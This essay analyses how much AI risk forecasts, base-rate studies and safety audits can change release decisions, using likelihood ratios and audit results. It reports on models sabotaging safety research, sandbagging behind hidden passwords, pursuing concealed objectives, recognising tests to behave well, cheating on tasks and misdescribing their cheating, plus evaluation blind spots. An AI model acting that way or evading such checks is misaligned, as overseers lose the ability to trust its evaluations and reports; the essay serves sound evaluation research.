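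McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored as more informative than all ten. Among questions with answers due in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For answers due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

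The highest score was 6.34% of the maximum, for a question about AI causing deaths on a large scale and society failing to respond effectively. A question about AI systems taking over administrative decisions scored 3.55%. The answer would be yes if, for example, such systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The highest-scoring website question, about whether researchers would solve the alignment of superintelligent AI, scored only 0.28%.

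The ninefold advantage is therefore over questions that were barely informative. The comparison also favours the interview questions, because people post questions on forecasting websites when they care about the answers, whether or not they are relevant to extinction. The eight forecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, so their scores may be a poor guide to what would change the minds of people who are more worried. Experts, for example, put more weight on questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. The method also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and fewer questions in future.

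Both studies rely on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be unreliable. Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts within two months because of growing interest in policy. The predictions also changed when participants thought for longer. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast.

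### Changes in belief and changes in decisions

A question that scores well on the institute's measure may still be useless to a developer, because the formula does not include costs. The entropy of a probability p measures uncertainty and equals −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p). In the running example, the developer's prior of 7% has an entropy of 0.110. Learning whether the base rate is 1% or 13% lowers it to an average of 0.096. The institute's value of information is the difference, 0.014, or about 13% of the maximum.

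That percentage doesn't depend on how bad the two errors are. But learning the base rate is worth 0.40 to the developer if releasing a dangerous system is 19 times as bad as restricting a safe one, and nothing if it is 3 times as bad.

The institute's measure can also put two pieces of information in the wrong order. Suppose a new test flags a fifth of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one:

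| What the developer learns | Entropy removed | Decision value, cost ratio 19 | Decision value, cost ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the weak evaluation | 5.6% | 0.079 | 0 |
| Base rate, exactly | 12.8% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Result of the new test | 15.2% | 0 | 0.042 |
| Result of the strong evaluation | 33.0% | 0.571 | 0.075 |

The new test removes more entropy than learning the base rate does, because a flag would prove that the system is dangerous. When the cost ratio is 19, the developer restricts by default, and a pass lowers the probability of danger only to 5.7%, still above the threshold, so the test is worthless. When the ratio is 3, the developer releases by default, so a flag changes the decision and the test is worth more than learning the base rate. No ranking based on probabilities alone can be right in both cases, as Howard argued against Shannon's measure.

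Blake and Yael show the same problem. The METR question was one of the best in the study, but it would have no decision value for either of them in a choice with a 5% threshold. Whatever the answer, Blake's forecast would be far below the threshold and Yael's would be far above it. The answer could change Yael's decision only if the threshold were between 19.4% and 30.5%, that is, if a missed danger were between about 2.3 and 4.2 times as bad as a needless restriction.

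Rosenberg and colleagues used their measures to find out why people disagree, so it makes sense to leave out costs. But costs matter for McCaslin and colleagues' additional aim of helping policymakers choose which questions to forecast. A policymaker could start with the institute's list of high-scoring questions, then check which answers would move someone across a threshold.

### Whose forecasts have been more accurate?

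Someone who cannot settle the dispute directly might look at which side has predicted better so far. On the speed of AI progress, the specialists in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters. Superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists were 2.5 times as accurate on AI benchmarks. The 2.5 figure is only a rough guide, because a language model wrote that summary and a ratio of accuracies depends heavily on the scoring rule.

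Specialists were more accurate about AI progress, which gives some support for trusting their higher estimates of the danger. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that extinction by 2100 was unlikely because AI would take too long to become powerful enough, and one said that their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. Faster progress weakens that argument. It also suggests that people who expect the world to change slowly may be relying on the wrong historical comparisons.

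But someone who correctly predicts when AI will master mathematics can still be wrong about the base rate of danger, which depends on what AI systems will tend to do and how well people will control them, as well as on what the systems will be able to do. The two groups agreed almost exactly about the chance of powerful AI by 2100, yet their forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

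One of the study's questions shows that a record on progress can be misleading. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. An AI solution by then would therefore count in the sceptics' favour, because they thought it more likely.

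After a solution, someone who started at even odds and judged the groups on this question alone would give the sceptics a two-thirds chance of being right about AI risk. That would be a strange conclusion to draw from an unexpectedly capable AI system. The participants had said in advance that the result would hardly matter. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without, and the concerned group's would be 20% with a solution and 23.75% without.

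The long time horizon is another reason for caution. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, but were much less accurate than over short periods. Nobody has a scored record of forecasting new technologies over 75 years, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result.

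Forecasts about dangerous behaviour or capabilities are a more direct test, and the groups differed widely on many of them. On the METR question, for example, the concerned group gave a median chance of 25% that evaluators would find dangerous capabilities by the end of 2030, and the sceptics gave 1%. If evaluators do find them, someone who started at even odds and judged the groups on this question alone would give the concerned group a 96% chance of being right. If they do not, that chance would fall only to 43%, because the concerned group also thought a finding was unlikely. Even a finding would not settle the whole dispute, because a model that can avoid being shut down may have no tendency to do so.

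## How much can an evaluation reveal about one AI system?

The strong and weak evaluations in the running example are hypothetical. To measure how accurate real ones are, researchers plant a flaw in an AI system, or in work that such a system might do, and ask auditors who don't know the truth to look for it. The auditors' detection rate gives the sensitivity, but a likelihood ratio also requires the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity). Several studies include no harmless cases, so developers can't get a false-alarm rate from them.

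### Audits that included harmless cases

AI companies increasingly use AI systems for safety research, and a dangerous system could corrupt the experiments. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert act as the saboteur. The expert carried out 10 new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes and the full record of the work for each audit, and they could use AI models and run their own experiments.

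The auditors gave each case a probability of sabotage, so the number of flags depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 54%, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged cases and 31% of the honest ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.51/0.31, or 1.6, and a pass has a ratio of 0.49/0.69, or 0.71. Both are closer to 1 than the weak evaluation's ratios of 2.5 and 0.625. If an audit of the developer's system were only this accurate, a pass would lower the probability of danger from 7% to 5.07%, which is just above the threshold, so the audit would be worth nothing.

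With a cut-off of 30%, the auditors flagged 82% of the sabotaged cases and 73% of the honest ones. A pass would lower the probability to 4.8% and the developer would release, but the audit would be worth only 0.012, about a fiftieth as much as the strong evaluation. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that at a base rate of 1%, only about 1.6% of flagged cases would involve sabotage.

Even these figures may overstate the auditors' accuracy. The AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing.

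The best AI auditors scored higher than the human auditors, with 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 for Claude Fable 5.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the scores for sabotaged and honest work followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.74 would correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of about 68% each. Such an evaluation would be worth about 0.20 to the developer, half as much as knowing the base rate.

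Other researchers have planted flaws in AI models themselves, though only in a few at a time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but the team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-thought, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and one of the sandbaggers. The other sandbagger was the only model they were confident a developer should deploy. In a second phase, when they could also train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but withdrew their flag from the other one, and they still flagged two of the harmless models.

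Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that didn't hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent tested these and two harmless models in about 2,100 conversations each. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because they obscured evidence from individual conversations.

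Three detections out of three and no false alarms out of two would give a flag an infinite likelihood ratio, but five models are too few to justify that. For the two small studies, the table therefore uses a standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one flag and one pass to each group. This is equivalent to treating every possible rate as equally likely before the audit.

| Audit | Flawed cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass | 7% prior after a pass |
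|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues, 54% cut-off | 51% | 31% | 1.6 | 0.71 | 5.1% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, 30% cut-off | 82% | 73% | 1.1 | 0.67 | 4.8% |
| Taylor and colleagues, no training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 15.8% |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 8.6% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3.2 | 0.27 | 2.0% |

It is more sensible to conclude that the flags from Taylor and colleagues' auditors carried little information than to take the results literally, which would make a flag evidence that a model is safe. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models across all their games are too few to estimate detection rates. The gap between the two small studies probably reflects how hard the flaws were to find, since only one team had tried to fool the auditors.

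A developer worried about sandbagging may be able to remove it without first detecting it. Both sandbaggers regained their full performance when Taylor and colleagues trained them on a single correct answer to a test question, so the team recommends that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging.

### Audits that report only detections

In an earlier audit at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents attempted the same task. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each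 model, found seven of ten planted behaviours. None of these results includes a false-alarm rate.

Even if only an audit's detection rate (its sensitivity) is known, that rate limits how reassuring a pass can be. The likelihood ratio of a pass is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, and specificity is at most 1, so the ratio is at least 1 − sensitivity. For an audit that finds 42% of flaws, the ratio is at least 0.58, so a pass can lower a 7% prior to 4.2% at best.

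A flag is harder to interpret because its likelihood ratio depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If auditors detect three out of four flaws, the ratio is 7.5 when the false-alarm rate is 10%, but only 1.5 when it is 50%.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test cases, consisting of 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best of the extra tools, which prompts the model to continue many pieces of text. On the models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the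 tools.

| Audit | Detection rate | Lowest possible likelihood ratio of a pass | Lowest a pass could take a 7% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, four human teams | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 1.8% |
| Hidden objective, one AI agent | 13% | 0.87 | 6.1% |
| Hidden objective, many AI agents | 42% | 0.58 | 4.2% |
| Ten planted behaviours, AI agent | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | 2.2% |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 0.65 | 4.6% |
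| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 0.42 | 3.1% |
| AuditBench, hardest models | 22.2% | 0.78 | 5.5% |

The last column assumes that the auditors never raise a false alarm, so real results would be worse. Even under this assumption, a pass from a single agent, or on the hardest models, would not change the developer's decision.

These limits apply only if a "detection" means the same thing in the study as in a release decision. The AuditBench agent had to name the behaviour, which is harder than suspecting that something is wrong. But it also knew there was something to find. It would have made ten guesses even about a harmless model, so it could never have passed one.

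Anthropic reports one result that did include models without a planted behaviour. In 88% of runs, an agent that designs tests for a given behaviour produced tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. If that meant sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 7.3 and a pass would have a ratio of 0.14, so the tests would be about as good as the strong evaluation. But the agent knew which behaviour to test for, and a developer looking for unknown dangers would not.

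Planted flaws can also be poor stand-ins for real ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. An auditor who misses a behaviour that a model barely has may not have made a mistake, so weakly planted behaviours make detection rates look too low.

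Other planted flaws may be too easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases. Auditors who could only converse with a model were much more successful when the model readily talked about its bias (a correlation of 0.79). If dangerous models in the real world talk less readily about their flaws, detection rates for planted flaws will overstate how often auditors would find real ones.

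### Why repeated passes stop helping

Running a mediocre evaluation many times has limited value because different auditors tend to miss the same things. The expert in Shenoy and colleagues' study used 33 methods of sabotage, and an average of 4.7 auditors had a chance to find each one. The auditors at least partly identified the method in 26% of these cases. If their misses had been independent, about a quarter of the methods would have escaped every auditor, but almost half did (16 of 33).

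Repetition helps least with a dangerous system that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. Suppose that a proportion u of dangerous systems are like this. Then:

chance of a run of passes if dangerous = u + (1 − u) × chance of the run for a dangerous system that does not recognise tests

More runs shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. A safe system passes with a probability of at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at least u however many times the system passes. The table shows the results for a test that never flags a safe system and catches 80% of the dangerous systems that don't recognise it.

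| Passes in a row | 7% prior, u = 0 | 7% prior, u = 30% | 20% prior, u = 0 | 20% prior, u = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2% | 0 | 7.0% |

The developer, with a prior of 7%, releases after one pass in either case. The pessimistic regulator, with a prior of 20%, was willing to approve a release after two passes from the strong evaluation, but should not approve after any number of passes if 30% of dangerous systems recognise every test. Passes can bring a prior below the threshold only if u, the share of dangerous systems that recognise every test, is less than the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. This limit is 70% for the developer and 21% for the regulator.

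If the test can raise false alarms, a long run of passes may even be evidence that a system is unsafe. The strong evaluation flags a safe system 10% of the time, so if those errors are independent, a safe system has only a 28% chance of passing 12 times in a row. A system that recognises every test is certain to pass all 12. When u is 30%, 12 passes have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so the developer should be slightly more worried than before the first test.

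### Dangers that tests rarely trigger

A system can pass every test and still be dangerous, even if it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses systems that misbehave only on inputs that are rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that fails only in snow, when its tests include hardly any snow but its owner lives in a snowy region.

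Let ε be the chance that a test input triggers the bad behaviour, δ the chance that an input in real use does, and L the extra loss when it happens. An evaluator observes the system's outputs on m random test inputs and estimates the expected loss in use. Srivastava proves that, for either a safe system or an unsafe one, the evaluator's average error must be at least:

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that none of the m inputs triggers the behaviour. When none does, the safe and unsafe systems give identical outputs, and the evaluator can only guess between them. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

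If a safe system never misbehaves, the same factor is the likelihood ratio of a clean run. With ε at 1 in 1,000, about 360 clean inputs would bring the developer's 7% below the threshold, and about 1,560 would bring the regulator's 20% below it. If ε is zero, the ratio stays at 1 however many inputs the evaluator tries.

Srivastava shows that choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where any input the evaluator picks has the same small chance of triggering the behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, he also constructs a system whose trigger no evaluator could find in a practical amount of time, even though every input in real use sets it off.

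An evaluator can get around this barrier by examining the system's internals. Suppose the evaluator has a probe that detects when the system is in its dangerous mode, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. By Srivastava's formula, about 20,000 inputs from real use and 20,000 from testing are enough to estimate the expected loss to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. But a developer may have few inputs from real use before a release.

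Srivastava's theorems show that a dangerous system could pass every test, but not how many dangerous systems would. A developer needs an estimate of this to judge how far to trust a run of passes. That estimate is a base rate, so even someone who relies entirely on evaluations needs some research on the prior.

Training can also make a test less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases that closely resembled a test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. After such training, passing the test is weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

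### How often models recognise tests

Models are good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

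Developers also check whether models mention, without prompting, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A low rate is less informative. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam made such remarks about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in one set of tests, but it warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

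*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that whether a model recognises a test and how it behaves can vary partly independently, but it also cites experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed the models' reasoning about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

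A model that tries to exploit a test may do it badly. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

None of these figures can be used as the value of u, the share of *dangerous* systems that recognise every test and behave well because of it. Models that are not trying to hide anything have little reason to change their behaviour when they suspect a test, but a dangerous one might have a strong reason, so u could be high even if ordinary models seldom do this. The 30% used for u here is an illustration.

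### When to study the test instead

After enough passes, repeating the same test has almost no value, but finding out whether the test works may be very valuable. In the regulator example, suppose there is a 30% chance that all dangerous systems of this type recognise the test and a 70% chance that none does. The test never flags a safe system, and this system has passed so many times that it could be dangerous only if it recognises the test. The regulator's probability of danger is now 7.0%, so restricting the system has an expected loss of 0.93.

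Suppose a study could settle whether dangerous systems recognise the test:

- With a probability of 65%, it will find that they don't. The passes then prove that the system is safe, and releasing it loses nothing.
- With a probability of 35%, it will find that they do. The passes then mean nothing, the regulator's probability returns to 20%, and restricting the system loses 0.80.

The average loss after the study is 0.28, so the study is worth 0.65 to the regulator. It is worth 0.13 to the developer with a prior of 7%. They would release the system after the same run of passes, so the study is useful to them only if it shows that the passes are uninformative.

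Researchers could do such a study by planting the problem in a model. Treutlein and colleagues did not test whether their auditors could catch a saboteur that recognises audits, but they suggest building one. Auditing several such models would measure how often the audit catches this kind of saboteur, which is the case that matters most.

Evaluators can also try to make their tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares tests with records of real coding work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to find out what might reveal that an AI system is being tested. Evaluators can make an artificial environment more realistic, but they may be unable to do much if the task itself reveals the test, because many of the dangers they test for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably do not yet give to AI systems.

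### One system and its class

A system that misbehaves openly is much easier to evaluate. The security company Gray Swan tracks how often AI models cheat on tasks. In its December 2026 results, one model cheated in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. The average across all the models would be a poor guide to either one.

A few runs would be enough to tell those two models apart. If the runs are independent, the chance of five runs without cheating is 96% for the first model and 0.7% for the second. Five clean runs therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.007, which makes them far stronger evidence than a pass in any of the audits described above.

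In other classes the average is more useful. AISI ran 475 cyber security tests on each of several models and counted how often they broke the rules to reach a goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% to 14.1% for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who knew only the average of these rates, about 12%, could estimate each model's rate to within three percentage points. A developer should therefore check how much systems in a class differ before relying on the class average.

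A cheating rate measures how often a system cheats, but the developer must still decide what rate would make the system dangerous. Why it cheats is harder to establish, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

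### A forecast of how far evidence would move one probability

The motive matters most for scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, for example by pretending to share their aims. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a chance of about 25% that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts would be scheming. If scheming was going to be a big problem, he saw a 55% chance that researchers would find "smoking guns" before AI became very powerful.

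We can calculate from these numbers how far the evidence should move him if we assume that smoking guns appear only when scheming is a big problem, and that his 25% is the probability that it is. He should then expect to find a smoking gun with probability 0.25 × 0.55, or about 14%, and finding one would raise his 25% to nearly 100%. The other 86% of the time, he would find none, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 and would lower his probability to 13%.

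A 13% chance of scheming is still much too high for a decision with a 5% threshold. Finding no smoking guns could bring a prior of 25% below that threshold only if a scheming system had at least an 84% chance of producing them.

Greenblatt also expected his probability to depend strongly on how developers design and train future models, including how much of a model's reasoning they can read. Such information about the prior has since changed at least one person's mind. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a probability of about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, whereas its author might have guessed about 25% in 2022. That change equals a likelihood ratio of 0.53, almost as strong as the absence of smoking guns in Greenblatt's forecast. One reason for it is that the ways models currently cheat during training mostly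 do not favour schemers. The author's view of vastly superhuman systems has hardly changed.

Direct evidence has been less decisive. Shenoy and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming. Cheating is common, but a model can cheat on a task without working against its developers more broadly.

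Finding no smoking guns also becomes less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests. If scheming had a 30% chance of producing them, rather than 55%, finding none would lower Greenblatt's 25% probability of scheming only to 19%.

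## How should effort be split when many systems must be judged?

A developer with thirty similar systems can apply a finding about the base rate to all of them rather than just one, without repeating the research. Each evaluation, however, mainly informs the decision about the system it tests. The number of systems can therefore determine whether it is more useful to study the base rate or to evaluate individual systems.

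### The break-even number

Suppose a study costing 5 units would show for certain whether the base rate is 1% or 13%. For a single system that is a bad purchase, since the finding is worth only 0.40. The weak evaluation is worth 0.079 for each system, and if it costs 0.02 each time, its net benefit is 0.059. A developer who knows the base rate has no further use for the weak evaluation, so it should buy one or the other. For n systems with the same base rate:

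net benefit of the study = 0.40n − 5

net benefit of weak evaluations = 0.059n

The study is better when 0.341n is more than 5, which means from 15 systems upwards.

The strong evaluation is worth 0.571 per system. If it costs 0.10, its net benefit is 0.471, which is more than the 0.40 from knowing the base rate, so a study of the base rate can never replace the evaluation, however many systems there are.

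| Systems | Base-rate study | Weak evaluations | Strong evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 23.6 |
| 250 | 95.0 | 14.8 | 117.8 |

A very large developer might still do both the study and strong evaluations. The option to skip the evaluations if the base rate turns out to be 1% is worth about 0.024 per system, so the study would be worthwhile for 213 or more systems.

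The study is more worthwhile when strong evaluations are scarce. Suppose the developer has enough skilled staff for only eight strong evaluations, and can give the other systems only the weak one. The study then becomes worthwhile once there are at least 23 systems, because it improves the decisions about all the systems that get only the weak evaluation.

Fifteen similar systems may be more than any one developer has. Three developers with five each would gain by funding the study together, but none would fund it alone, because it would cost 5 and bring each developer a benefit of only 2. Developers acting separately will therefore tend to fund too little base-rate research, and a government or charity may have to pay for it.

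### Imperfect studies and changing base rates

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose the study names the right base rate with probability r, whichever rate that is. As before, only a finding of 1% changes the decision. Releasing on a correct finding saves 0.80 per system, and releasing on a wrong one costs an extra 1.60. So:

value per system = (r/2) × 0.80 − ((1 − r)/2) × 1.60 = 1.2r − 0.8

If the study is 90% accurate, it is worth 0.28 per system, and the break-even number rises from 15 systems to 23. At 80% accuracy, it is worth 0.16 per system. A finding of 1% would then leave the probability of danger at 3.4%, where the weak evaluation is useful again. A developer who used both the study and the weak evaluation would need 33 systems to break even on the study.

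A wrong study also misleads the developer about every system at once. With 30 systems, a mistaken finding of 1% would lead the developer to release about four dangerous ones, while errors in separate evaluations would probably be more spread out.

The base rate may also change as developers adopt new designs and training methods. Suppose that with each new generation of models there is a 10% chance that the base rate switches from 1% to 13% or back. A perfect study then loses value like this:

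| Generations since the study | Chance that its finding is still true | Value per system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 66% | 0 |

A developer that releases five systems per generation would break even at the 29th system, in the sixth generation, rather than at the 15th. Even that assumes the developer goes back to weak evaluations when they become worthwhile.

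Nobody has measured how quickly the base rate of dangerous AI changes, but *Reliability of AI Agents* measures how quickly evidence about one AI system goes out of date. Reviewers scored 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. After about five weeks without new scores, uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change that followed a software update. The five-week estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the change in reliability came in a few sudden steps, and the firm's records show no update that would explain the largest one.

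The paper also derives how often to measure again. If each batch of tests is precise compared with the drift between batches, then:

best interval = √(2c / (κq))

Here c is the cost of a batch, q is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ converts variance into losses. The firm should test twice as often if drift becomes four times as fast, and half as often if testing becomes four times as expensive. The same reasoning applies to how often to repeat a base-rate study, although a developer would have to guess q.

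A change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in the systems. At one firm, two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined in May, the average score stopped rising, although the agent was improving. The firm could correct for this because both reviewers scored part of each later batch. Likewise, a developer who wants to compare flag rates across generations should run both the old and new tests on some of the same systems.

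### Estimating a base rate from flags

A developer who evaluates many systems also learns about their base rate, but the share of systems flagged is a poor estimate of it, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed dangers. If the base rate is b, the expected flag rate f is:

f = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for b gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, now known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

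b = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the strong evaluation flags 15 systems out of 100, the estimated base rate is 0.05/0.70, or 7.1%, which is less than half the raw rate. If it flags fewer than ten, the formula gives a negative number, which is usually treated as zero.

The estimate needs a lot of systems. With the strong evaluation, the expected flag rate is 10.7% if the base rate is 1% and 19.1% if it is 13%. With the weak one, the two flag rates are 20.3% and 23.9%, which are much harder to tell apart. The standard error of a flag rate is √(f(1 − f)/n), so the gap between the two rates equals two standard errors when

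n = 4f(1 − f) / gap²

This takes about 70 systems with the strong evaluation and about 530 with the weak one, assuming the flag rate expected at the 7% prior. An audit as inaccurate as the one Shenoy and colleagues studied, at their 54% cut-off, would need about 1,500. These numbers far exceed the number of frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. Developers could add smaller models or modified versions of the same model, but these may have a different base rate, and a group of near-copies provides little more information than one system.

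Two standard errors is a scientific standard, but a developer can act on weaker evidence. Fifty strong evaluations take 5 units, the same as the base-rate study. Starting from even odds, their flags would point to the right base rate about 80% of the time. These results would be worth 0.18 for each additional system the developer had no time to test, on top of their value for judging the 50 tested systems.

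The correction depends on accurate figures, especially for specificity. Suppose again that the test flags 15 systems out of 100. If its specificity is 86% rather than 90%, the estimated base rate falls from 7.1% to 1.5%. If it is 95%, the estimate rises to 13.3%. An error of a few points in specificity can therefore move the estimate across the whole disputed range, from 1% to 13%. Even testing 100 systems known to be safe would leave a standard error of three points in the specificity. Sensitivity matters much less here because few of the systems are dangerous. Lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only to 8.3%.

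### When one system turns out to be dangerous

A single result also changes the probabilities for similar systems. Howard illustrated this with nuclear power plants and gave the general reason. Anyone who isn't certain that a coin is fair should think heads more likely after seeing a head, because the toss is evidence about the coin. If m is the mean of the uncertain base rate, the probability that a second system is dangerous, given that the first one is, is:

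m + variance / m

In the running example, the base rate has a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so finding one dangerous system raises the probability that the next is dangerous to 12.1%. If the developer were certain of the base rate, the variance would be zero and finding one dangerous system would not change that probability.

The effect can be proportionally larger when failures are rare. Suppose engineers give a 90% chance that plants of a certain design fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 100. The probability that a given plant fails in a year is 0.11%. After one failure, the probability for a second plant is 0.92%, more than eight times as high. It rises because the first failure makes it more likely that the design has the higher failure rate, even if the plants have no physical effect on each other.

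A flag has a weaker effect than a confirmed danger. If the strong evaluation flags one system, the probability that each untested system in the class is dangerous rises from 7% to 8.7%. That is above 7.8%, the top of the weak evaluation's range, so the developer should stop using the weak evaluation on those systems. If the system passes, the probability falls to 6.7%. A confirmed danger is also a reason to re-examine similar systems that the developer has already released.

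### Dividing a budget

These results suggest an order of work for a developer, regulator or funder with a limited budget for base-rate studies, evaluations and checks on the tests.

1. List the decisions that new information could change, and check that someone has the authority and the staff to act on each possible result. Drop any study or test that fails this check.

2. Group the systems into classes that probably share a base rate. For each class, compare the plausible base rates with the range of the best affordable evaluation, as for a single system, to see whether more information could help and which kind to try first.

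3. If a base-rate study is still an option, divide its cost by the extra net benefit that it would bring per system. The result is the break-even number. Count only the systems that the developer will judge before the base rate is likely to have changed, and include other developers' systems if they will share the cost and the findings.

4. Check how accurate a test is if doubts about it would change what the developer does with a result, or if the developer plans to estimate the base rate from its flags. Like a base-rate study, this check is useful for every system that the test will cover.

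5. Spend in stages, starting with the cheaper source of information, and update the base rate after each batch of results. Stop evaluating a class once another evaluation costs more than it is worth.

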